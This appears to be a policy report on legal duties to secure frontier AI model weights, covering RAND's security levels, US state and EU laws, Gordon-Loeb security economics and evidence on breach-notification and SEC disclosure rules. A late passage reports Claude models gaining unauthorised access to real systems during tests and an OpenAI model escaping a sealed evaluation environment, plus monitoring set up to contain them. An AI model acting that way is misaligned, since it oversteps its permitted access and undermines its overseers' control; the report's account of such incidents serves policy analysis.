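# Prescriptive and disclosure-based legal duties to secure frontier AI model weights

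## Model weights, their attackers and the forms a security duty can take

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, mostly keep their weights on servers they control and sell access to the models' outputs. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have passed laws relevant to how these companies protect their weights from theft.

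The state laws require little actual security. They mostly make companies describe their security practices. A legislature can also require a plan, reasonable care, specific controls or a particular result. Regulators of hospitals, banks, defence contractors, chemical plants and nuclear sites have tried all of these approaches, and much of the debate over requiring more of AI developers draws on their experience.

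### What a thief gets

RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* that weights deserve protection ahead of a developer's other secrets because they are the product of all its spending on data, algorithmic know-how and large amounts of computing. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the finished weights avoids the cost of training but still needs computers to run the model, at a cost RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

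Weights are also more practical to protect than architectures or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and developers gather much of their training data from public sources. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and bandwidth, which gives a defender some chance of noticing. Most uses of a model also do not require anyone to read the full set of weights.

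A developer that runs a model on its own machines can go on correcting it after release. It can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and patch newly found weaknesses. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a CBS News article, describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A developer can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's hardware, and it cannot recall the copy. The holder needs no account, keeps the only logs and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, are "effectively meaningless". A stolen model is in the same position, except that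 its developer never chose to publish its weights.

How much the theft of a model's weights matters depends on how capable the freely available models already are. RAND left published models out of its analysis because there is no benefit in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, concedes that K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but claims frontier-level results in some categories. A weight-security law protects roughly the lead that closed models have over open ones, so if open models caught up, most of the public-safety case for the law would disappear.

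Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, for example by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (OKDIARIO, 2026) summarises a note on unauthorised distillation that OpenAI published on 20 November 2026. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and warns that a distilled copy can keep the original's abilities but lose its safeguards. In one internal test, automated attacks recovered the model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2 per cent of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. A duty to secure the weights does not cover these defences, which operate where customers use the model. Even if a government enforced that duty perfectly,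 rivals could still copy much of what it wanted to protect.

### The record of theft

RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's LLaMA, in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, in early 2024. Nobody broke into either developer's own systems. Meta had given LLaMA to outside researchers and Mistral had given its model to early customers, and in each case someone with that access passed the model on.

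As far as public reporting goes, no developer or government had confirmed by December 2026 that an attacker had broken into a frontier developer and taken its weights. The nearest recent case is a reminder that the threat may come from an insider. In October 2026 US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven and, as reported, concerns eavesdropping rather than weights. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that anyone who could access the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a story carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states.

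The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. A government that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret. A developer that did notice might not disclose it either, because the American state laws require it to report a theft of weights as such only if the theft causes death or bodily injury.

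### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

Whether model weights are secure depends on who is attacking them. RAND sorted hacking operations into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and matched each class to the security level, SL1 to SL5, that a developer would need to withstand it. The classes mark thresholds along a continuum, so the figures below are orders of magnitude.

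| Attacker class | Rough scale of the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person with their own tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 |
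| Leading state-level institutions on routine operations | A hundred people with mixed skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 |
| The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | SL5 |

Most of the difficulty lies in moving from SL3 to SL5. At SL3 a developer plans for gangs and disloyal employees. It gathers its copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, cuts the number of people who can reach them, gives everyone else interfaces that resist copying, and runs a programme for spotting insider threats. This is demanding, but a well-run company could do it with known methods. At SL5 the developer must assume that a foreign service has tampered with its hardware before delivery, recruited some of its staff and found software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND's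 proposals for SL5 include completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how much data can pass between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. RAND also proposes special hardware that would run the model without exposing the weights, much as banks use sealed modules to guard cryptographic keys. In 2024 it listed this hardware as something for the industry to develop.

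RAND assumed that customers need these models online almost all the time, which limits how far a company can isolate them. It also made more cautious claims about higher security levels. It described an SL3 system as likely to stop the class of attacker it is meant for, but said only that a developer at SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations.

The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including six government information-security specialists and eight senior security staff from frontier companies, and took a rough average of their opinions on which attackers could carry out which attacks. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and no one has tested whether an SL3 data centre would stop a criminal syndicate. The scale is valuable as a shared vocabulary, and RAND offered it partly for that reason. Companies write their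 own threat models, often with good reason to keep the details private, and one security team's idiosyncratic view can have consequences well beyond the firm. But the evidence behind the scale was not meant to support a legal requirement, such as a statute that mandates "SL4".

### One requirement in five forms

One modest requirement would be that no single employee can copy the weights. A legislature could write it in any of the following ways, listed roughly from lightest to heaviest.

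- A disclosure duty makes a firm describe its security practices or incidents and sets no level of security. *The developer shall publish a description of how it prevents a single employee from copying the weights.*
- A plan-based duty makes a firm assess its own risks, write a security plan and follow it. *The developer shall assess the risk that one employee copies the weights, adopt a written plan to address that risk, and carry out the plan.*
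- A reasonable-care duty is a general one, to which a regulator or court gives content case by case. *The developer shall take reasonable measures to prevent its employees from copying the weights without authority.*
- A prescriptive duty makes a firm put specified controls in place. *The developer shall configure every system that holds the weights so that no export can begin until two authorised employees approve it, and shall log each export.*
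- An outcome duty fixes the result and leaves the means to the firm. *No single employee shall be able to copy the weights out of the developer's systems.*

Suppose an engineer with administrator rights copies the weights onto a drive and walks out with it. Under the disclosure duty, the developer has broken the law only if its description of its security was false or missing, so a company that truthfully disclosed that it trusted its administrators has complied. Under the plan-based duty, the parties would argue about whether the company followed its plan, and perhaps about whether its risk assessment was serious. Under the reasonable-care duty, they would have to establish what comparable firms were doing at the time and what a precaution against the theft would have cost.

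Under the prescriptive duty, an inspector could have found the fault months earlier by checking the settings, which is the main advantage of such rules. But if the two-person rule was on and the engineer took the weights through a debugging tool that nobody had thought of as an export, the developer complied and the weights were still stolen. The theft itself puts the developer in violation only under the outcome duty. Compliance with that duty is also very hard to check in advance, because showing that no employee can take the weights means searching for every route one might use.

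The ordering is loose, because a prescriptive rule requiring passwords costs a firm less than a plan-based duty it takes seriously, and real laws mix the forms. A statute could use RAND's scale in two ways. It could require developers to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, which is SL3 as an outcome duty, or it could copy RAND's list of SL3 measures, which would be a prescriptive duty. A developer might satisfy either duty without satisfying the other.

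### Where the present laws stand

The three state laws follow one template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their provisions on weights bind developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each centers on a document called a frontier AI framework, in which the developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The verbs in the enacted texts matter because a summary can easily turn a duty to describe safeguards into a duty to adopt them.

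Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and his office presented it as a move towards transparency and "trust but verify" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that "describes how" it approaches a list of topics. One topic is the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) rightly lists these practices among the things a company must describe. The law sets no level of protection, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that the commitments in a framework are legally binding. SB 53 is therefore a disclosure duty combined with half of a plan-based duty, because the company chooses its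 commitments but must then keep them. Anthropic, which has published a framework under the law, approves of the flexibility this gives developers. The obvious objection is that a developer can limit its obligations by promising little.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics, which calls for a fuller description but no additional security. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a developer's failure to comply with its own framework counts as a violation. A new office within the Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the Act, but the additions the Act suggests are further reporting and publication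 requirements rather than security controls. The amendment also narrowed what developers must report. Mondaq described an earlier version in which unauthorised access to the weights was itself an example of a reportable safety incident. In the final version such access counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer need not tell the office about a covert copy made for later use.

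Accounts of the Illinois law, SB 315, conflict on whether it prescribes security measures or requires disclosure. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, describes it as a requirement to "identify, assess and mitigate cybersecurity risks". The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes a duty to disclose safety practices publicly. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, supports the law firm's description. A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that "describes how" it "approaches" ten matters. The seventh is cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights, in the same words as New York's law.

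The Illinois Act's operative clause on weights sets no minimum level of security, though the Act's definitions give the other reading some support. They describe a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and catastrophic risk includes harm from a developer's *storage* of a model. Someone could argue that a document with nothing serious in it about theft therefore doesn't qualify as a framework, but that argument would have to derive a minimum level of security from a definition. Illinois attaches the same penalties as New York to a developer's breach of its own framework, and adds an annual independent audit. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty starts only in 2028. None of the three state laws by itself forbids a developer to let one employee copy the weights, but each penalises a developer that promises in its framework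 to prevent this and fails to do so.

The European Union goes further in Article 55 of its AI Act, which obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate", so the duty is close to one of reasonable care. Developers can show compliance by signing and following the voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A signatory must specify which attackers it means to withstand, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and adopt security measures that meet that goal. The Code lists particular controls, and a signatory that departs from one must achieve the same objective by other means. This is a plan-based duty with prescriptive defaults, and the Code is the only one of the four regimes that ties security to a named attacker, though the signatory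 does the naming. The Code also requires signatories to cover any other attackers they expect. Depending on how strictly the regulator reads that requirement, a developer might be able to plan only for criminals and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3, and leave out foreign intelligence services.

### Four questions for the older regimes

A legislature that wanted more than this would have to choose among the more demanding forms of duty. Regulators in other fields have already used each of them, and their experience is worth comparing on four questions.

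How much the regulator must know depends on the duty. Officials can enforce a duty to publish by checking a website, though catching a false description takes more than that. To draft a sensible two-person rule, they have to understand how weights move between training clusters, backup systems and the servers that handle customer requests. To judge a claim to meet SL5, they need to know what the best-resourced states can do, and most people with that knowledge work for intelligence agencies.

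Security duties differ in how quickly they go out of date. A rule that requires a specific control reflects engineering opinion from the year it was drafted. A rule that names a class of attacker should last longer, because the developer has to keep up as those attackers improve, but someone has to keep revising the description of the attacker.

A law can cite an outside technical standard for the details and let the engineers who maintain that standard update them. The state laws already require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, without specifying which ones. RAND's scale is an obvious candidate for model weights, but RAND wrote it to inform security plans and policy discussions, not for inspectors to test whether a company complies.

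Security duties also differ in how much they change what firms spend on security. Writing a framework that records existing practice takes a few lawyers' time. Isolated networks and new hardware cost far more, and they slow down the researchers who use them. A law's text shows what firms must do or publish, but it takes empirical evidence to show whether they protect the weights better than they would have without the law. The answer depends partly on how much they already had reason to spend.

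## Why a developer may spend too little on protecting weights

A company with valuable weights has reasons to guard them whatever the law requires. The strength of those reasons depends largely on how much of the damage from a theft the company itself would bear. Economists usually start from a 2002 model by two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, which applies to any firm with information worth stealing.

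### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculate the expected loss of a firm that spends nothing more on security as v × t × λ. Here v, the vulnerability, is the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending; t, the threat probability, is the chance that someone attacks; and λ, the loss, is what a breach would cost the firm in money.

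The firm cannot change t or λ in this model, but it can lower the chance that an attack succeeds by spending an amount z. Gordon and Loeb call the new chance S(z, v). It starts at v when z is zero and falls towards zero as spending rises, but each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. A firm that cares only about averages, and not about risk as such, picks the z that minimises its total cost:

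S(z, v) × t × λ + z

The sum of a developer's security spending and its expected losses from theft is lowest when the last dollar spent on security prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Any further spending costs the developer more than it saves.

For two broad classes of the function S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss, and is usually well below that. The 37 per cent is a ceiling, though people sometimes quote it as a target. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 paper on applying the model, cites later work that extended the ceiling to more functions and other work that found functions for which it fails.

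They also found a result that matters more for model weights. Under some assumptions, the best amount to spend on protecting information rises with its vulnerability and then falls. A firm should then spend little or nothing on extremely vulnerable information, because protecting it costs too much for what the money achieves. A developer that expects the most capable states to break in whatever it does could reasonably conclude that it should spend its money on stopping criminals.

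The analysis so far covers only the firm's own loss. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors extended the model to breaches that also hurt other people. The firm still spends the same amount, because it does not pay for their losses, but the best amount for society rises by at most 37 per cent of the expected loss to others, again for the functions they studied.

### An invented developer

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose that someone is certain to try to steal a developer's weights, and that the chance of success is 0.2 / (1 + 0.02z), where z is the developer's extra spending on security in millions of dollars. With no extra spending, the chance is 20 per cent. The first $50 million halves it to 10 per cent, and halving it again takes another $100 million.

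If a theft would cost the developer $5 billion, its best choice is to spend about $174 million on security, which leaves a 4.5 per cent chance of a breach. Spending another $1 million would lower that chance by roughly 0.02 percentage points and reduce the developer's expected loss by about $1 million. If the theft would also cost everyone else $45 billion, the same extra $1 million would reduce the total expected loss by about $10 million, but the developer would receive only a tenth of that benefit. Someone who took the full $50 billion loss into account would spend about $657 million.

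| | Developer counts its own $5bn | Decision-maker counts the full $50bn |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on security | $174m | $657m |
| Chance of a breach | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Expected loss to the developer | $224m | $71m |
| Expected loss to everyone, developer included | $2.24bn | $0.71bn |

A developer that voluntarily raised its spending from $174 million (first column) to $657 million (second column) would pay $483 million more and save only $153 million, leaving it about $330 million worse off on average. Society would be about $1 billion better off. Both spending levels are far below the 37 per cent ceiling, since $174 million is 17 per cent of the developer's initial expected loss and $657 million is 7 per cent of everyone's.

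Nobody knows the real curve for a frontier developer, or the real losses. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the loss stays below some very large number. They wrote that their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophes, where people stop being indifferent to risk and would pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. If the $45 billion stands for a small chance of something like an engineered pandemic, then $657 million is probably too low, and the gap between private and public interests is wider than the table shows.

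The smooth curve is another simplification. Gordon and Loeb defended it on the grounds that a firm can usually break its spending into small increments. That is plausible for monitoring staff and access controls, but less so for an isolated research network, which protects nothing until it is almost complete. A developer might therefore stop at a cheap level of security even though a much more expensive one would be worth the money to it.

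### Rivals, research speed and foreign states

Security takes time as well as money, and a developer's competitors may not spend that time. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other industries enforce security standards, warns that companies racing to build more capable systems may treat security as a burden that delays them. A developer that believes its peers are not investing in security has less reason to do so itself. The study cites former employees of frontier companies who said that a desire not to slow down led to a lax approach to safety and security.

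A competitor's weak security also reduces the public benefit of a careful developer's spending. If two companies hold models of similar ability, a foreign intelligence service can steal whichever is less well protected. The careful company keeps its trade secret, but everyone else faces much the same danger as before.

Anthropic makes a version of this argument about its own conduct in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument is plausible but convenient, since every competing developer can make it. If they all do, none of them adopts the stronger protections, even if each would have accepted a rule that bound everyone.

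The strongest protections would also slow down the developer's own researchers. By May 2026, early discussions had left Anthropic sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the effect on productivity. It had not focused on the matching physical security controls, "in favor of other work". A developer that slows its research alone might lose its lead. A rule that applied to all of its competitors would remove at least part of that worry.

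A single company may also be unable to secure its weights against the best-resourced states, however much it spends. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic cited that judgement in 2026 when it explained why it would not promise to reach the highest levels of protection on its own. A law that ordered one developer to reach SL5 would not supply the intelligence, staff vetting or secure hardware that the developer lacks.

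### The case that developers will spend enough

Mitch and colleagues also set out the case against government involvement. Developers have their own reasons to protect weights, which are among the most expensive trade secrets a company can own. A developer that lost them could also lose customers and reputation. The leading developers have skilled staff and plenty of money. Anthropic has announced a funding round of $65 billion, about a hundred times the larger spending figure in the invented example. Several companies also published security frameworks before any law required them to. Strict rules could keep smaller firms out of the market, or give an advantage to foreign competitors that do not have to follow them.

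The Gordon-Loeb model supports this view if the developer bears enough of the loss. If the hypothetical developer stood to lose $25 billion of the $50 billion itself, it would spend $450 million and cut the chance of a breach to 2 per cent, which is close to the best result for society. So the main disagreement is about who would bear the cost of a theft.

The public would probably bear most of the loss from a theft in the cases that worry governments. The developer can still sell access to its model after a theft. It would lose sales to a rival company that sold the stolen model, but it might lose almost none if a government quietly used the model for cyberattacks or a group used it to work on a weapon. Wealth does not change the developer's incentive much. A rich firm can afford more security than a poor one, but in the economic model both stop spending when another dollar of security no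 longer saves them a dollar.

The voluntary frameworks are better evidence for the optimists, because they show companies accepting costs they could have avoided. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's announcement of its rewritten policy, says the original 2023 version pushed the company to develop stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which include protections against the theft of weights. It says it did so alone and at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

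But a company can change commitments it wrote itself. In the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. It said that the weapons risk at that level came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. That may well be right, but Anthropic didn't need any outsider's agreement to make the change.

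### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is now one of the industry-wide recommendations, for models that could substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons or that could automate AI research. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

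According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required measures in place, but did not weaken any existing protection. Whether it will pause now depends on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match them, and delay until it does. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

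Holden Karnofsky, in his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy always let the company revise its key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that if the new policy's industry-wide list describes what safety requires, anything less from Anthropic is insufficient by the company's own account. Both are right, and together they describe the underinvestment problem fairly well, because a company can believe that a level of protection is necessary and still decline to pay for it alone.

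Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide effort to strengthen security that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. It also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

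Anthropic's transfer of engineers began in April, as Fortune (2026) also reported, and most teams had finished by early summer. It was therefore not a response to that summer's incidents, although Anthropic disclosed it in a post about them. The company had reported on 30 July that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentioned the engineers alongside the pauses that followed. Anthropic said it made the transfer because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because its own use of AI agents and its infrastructure were growing faster than its defences. This is some of the best evidence for the optimists, since a developer gave up product work for security before any public failure forced it to.

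In May Anthropic also postponed the first phase of its research into extreme security, which included the isolated-network prototypes, from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could help with the general hardening. That was probably sensible, because ordinary weaknesses are cheaper to fix and more attackers can exploit them. It also fits the Gordon-Loeb result about extreme vulnerability, in that the money went first to threats a company can do something about.

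The incidents mostly led to spending on a different problem, that of containing a company's own models. Anthropic paused some tests and training and built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment. OpenAI, whose models had escaped a sealed environment during an evaluation, introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes and pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune. These measures help against weight theft mainly where a model might copy itself out or attack the systems around it. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, criticised in a letter how late the attention came. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, and the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

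Anthropic's posts describe the April effort by the number of engineers involved and tasks finished. They give no budget and no estimate of how much harder the weights are to steal. An outsider can tell that the company did more than before, but not whether its level of protection is closer to what is best for its shareholders or what would be best for the public.

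## Breach-notification laws, SEC rules and security spending

A disclosure law can lead companies to spend more on security without requiring any security measures. If a company has to announce its breaches, customers may leave, investors may sell their shares, insurers may raise their premiums and people whose data it lost may sue. The prospect of these losses gives managers a reason to prevent breaches. In terms of the Gordon-Loeb model, a duty to disclose raises the company's own loss from a breach, and with it the amount worth spending on prevention. According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024), disclosure laws are presumed to improve security mainly because companies fear losing revenue if customers refuse to buy from them after a breach.

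A duty to disclose breaches may not improve security if the company never notices the breach or keeps quiet about it, or if outsiders don't care or have no alternative to the company. The United States has two forms of disclosure duty. State laws require companies to report breaches of personal data to the people affected. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires public companies to report serious incidents and describe each year how they manage cyber risk. Neither form sets a minimum level of security.

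### State laws on personal data

California passed the first state breach-notification law in 2002. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) recounts that the bill was already before the legislature when hackers broke into a data centre that held sensitive information about state officials, including legislators. The centre's managers waited two months to tell them. The bill then passed quickly, with no recorded vote against it.

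California's breach-notification law covers personal information, such as a name together with a social security or account number. A company that discovers unauthorised access to this information must promptly tell its Californian customers, who can sue if it doesn't. According to *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work* (Kesari, 2023), all fifty states adopted such a law between 2003 and 2018, and most copied California's. The basic duty has not become outdated because a company can notify its customers in the same way whatever technology it uses.

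Legislators hoped that breach-notification laws would lead customers to protect themselves after a breach, and companies to invest in security to avoid the embarrassment of one. To study the first effect, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared consumers' reports of identity theft across states as states adopted the laws. They found that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 per cent. This doesn't show that companies became more secure, because identity theft also falls when people who are notified of a breach freeze their accounts.

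Murciano-Goroff used the age of companies' web server software to look for a change in their behaviour. Older versions tend to have flaws that attackers already know about. The Internet Archive's records of company websites often show which version a server was running, and he worked out how many months old each version was. He then compared companies based in California with companies elsewhere, before and after the law. He included only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, grocery shops and nursing homes, because those outside California have few Californian customers and little reason to respond to a Californian law. The main comparison covers about 14,000 websites that ran Apache, the most popular server software of the time.

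After California's breach-notification law, the first in the country, companies there ran server software about 0.33 months (ten days) newer than they otherwise would have, an improvement of 1.7 per cent on an average age of 19 months. Some companies hid their version numbers, and under the most favourable assumption about them the improvement was 0.49 months (15 days), or 2.7 per cent. The law had no significant effect among companies that used Microsoft's server software, though the data for those companies show only major versions.

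Murciano-Goroff also found that, between 2005 and 2018, companies with older software were more likely to have a publicly known hack. He does not claim that the old software caused the hacks. If it did, his estimates would imply that using software ten to fifteen days newer lowers the odds of a hack by less than half a per cent.

He reports a larger improvement, of roughly 7 to 8 per cent, at companies with more than 250 employees, but the published figures conflict. They put the improvement at about 0.49 months for smaller companies and 1.5 months for larger ones, yet the average for all companies is 0.33 months, and an average can't be lower than both of its parts. The figures would be consistent if the extra effect at large companies had the opposite sign, which would mean their software became older after the law. It would be unwise to rely on this result in either direction when considering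 AI developers, which are mostly large.

### Breaches, budgets and cash

Studies that count breaches disagree about whether notification laws reduce them. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* compared companies as their states adopted laws at different times and found a significant reduction in breaches. Companies subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix IT-related weaknesses in their internal controls. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches* used a similar method and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches.

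The effect of breach-notification laws is hard to measure partly because the laws change how many breaches become public. Where no law requires notice, a breach may never be disclosed, so a new law can raise the number of recorded breaches even if it reduces the actual number. Researchers who don't correct for this will tend to underestimate any benefit.

*Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates* finds that the cost of equity, the return shareholders demand for holding a company's stock, fell on average after states passed breach-notification laws. It fell less at companies that had already acted to reduce their cyber risk, which suggests that shareholders were responding to new precautions and not just to better information. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading*, a working paper, reports that companies raised their cyber-related investment if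 they were in states with stricter laws or faced a higher risk of a breach. Other companies did not, and the rise in insiders' trading profits after the laws was concentrated partly among them.

A company can also prepare for an expensive breach without making one less likely. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that companies held more cash after breach-notification laws passed. Cash helps a company survive a breach but doesn't protect the people whose data the company loses.

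The timing of security spending is another reason for caution. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022), a study of how companies hire after data breaches, cites earlier research showing that most companies invest in security retroactively, if at all. Hiring a good security team after a first breach can still protect a retailer's future customers, but it cannot undo the theft of an AI developer's best model, though it may protect that model's successor.

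Some breach laws push companies towards encryption in particular. A company that loses encrypted data often doesn't have to notify anyone. According to Murciano-Goroff's summary, Miller and Tucker found in 2011 that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states with this exemption. The exemption is a mild form of prescriptive duty, since a company can forgo encryption and accept the duty to notify. It may well influence companies more than the general threat of embarrassment does, because they know exactly what to buy and what they get in return. But it rewards only the control that the legislature named.

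Organisations that hold health data face more public embarrassment after a breach. Federal law requires them to report breaches, and the Department of Health and Human Services publishes a searchable list of those that affected 500 or more people, with the name of each organisation. Journalists, patients and lawyers can all use the list. It is much less useful for measuring security, since it can grow when attacks increase, when hospitals get better at detecting them or when more hospitals report honestly.

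### The SEC's 2023 rules

The SEC adopted its cybersecurity rules on 26 July 2023. One of them, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, requires a public company to disclose the nature, scope and timing of any material cybersecurity incident (freewritings.law, *SIFMA and Other Industry Groups Petition SEC for Rescission of Cybersecurity Disclosure*, 2025). "Material" means serious enough that a reasonable investor would want to know. The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The SEC required less technical detail than it had first proposed, partly because attackers might have used it.

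The other rule, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, requires companies to describe their cybersecurity policies and governance in detail each year, according to Katten's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda Describes Various Areas for Disclosure Reform*. Foreign companies listed in the United States have parallel duties.

Companies seldom report a material incident under the SEC's cyberattack rule. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* cites a count by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which found that 29 companies did so in the two years after the SEC clarified the rule's scope in 2024. Another 50 reported incidents voluntarily. The United States has about 4,700 exchange-listed companies, so very few of them report a material incident in any year. The rule could still influence the others if they fear having to file, but we can't tell from the filings how much.

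The 2024 clarification shows how disclosure can change while security stays the same. SEC staff told companies to use a separate, voluntary part of the form for incidents they had not judged material. Companies could follow this advice by changing where they reported an incident, without installing anything or hiring anyone.

The annual rule is harder to assess because a company can hire a better lawyer to improve its description without improving its security. Security budgets would be a more direct measure, but companies publish little about them. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* notes this gap and encourages companies to disclose their security investments voluntarily because of the effect on their cost of capital. Murciano-Goroff avoided the problem because he could see how old a company's server software was without asking the company. A convincing test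 of Item 106 would need similar data, such as job advertisements or visible software versions, from companies that are subject to the rule and companies that aren't.

Some of the rule's critics believe it changes behaviour. Uyeda (2026), an SEC commissioner, argued in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda on Modernizing Securities Regulation* that requirements like this one are "likely shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". He meant this as a criticism, because he thinks disclosure rules should generally not determine what companies do, but someone who wanted better security could cite the same effect in the rule's favour. The claim is one commissioner's opinion about what is likely.

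Another commissioner, Hester Peirce, voted against the rules in 2023 and called them a "compliance checklist" that the SEC "is not qualified to write". Disclosure is supposed to require little expertise from the regulator, since the company supplies the facts. Peirce objected that the regulator still has to choose the topics, and companies may treat them as a list of things they ought to have. If Uyeda and Peirce are right about how companies respond, how well even a pure disclosure duty works depends partly on whether the regulator understands security.

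The rules may not last. Five financial trade associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the incident rule, and in April 2026 they asked the SEC to rescind both rules or narrow them significantly (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). They argue that banks already report incidents confidentially to their regulators. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told American Banker that confidential and public reports serve different purposes, and that repeal would stop the market from pricing how well a company manages cyber risk.

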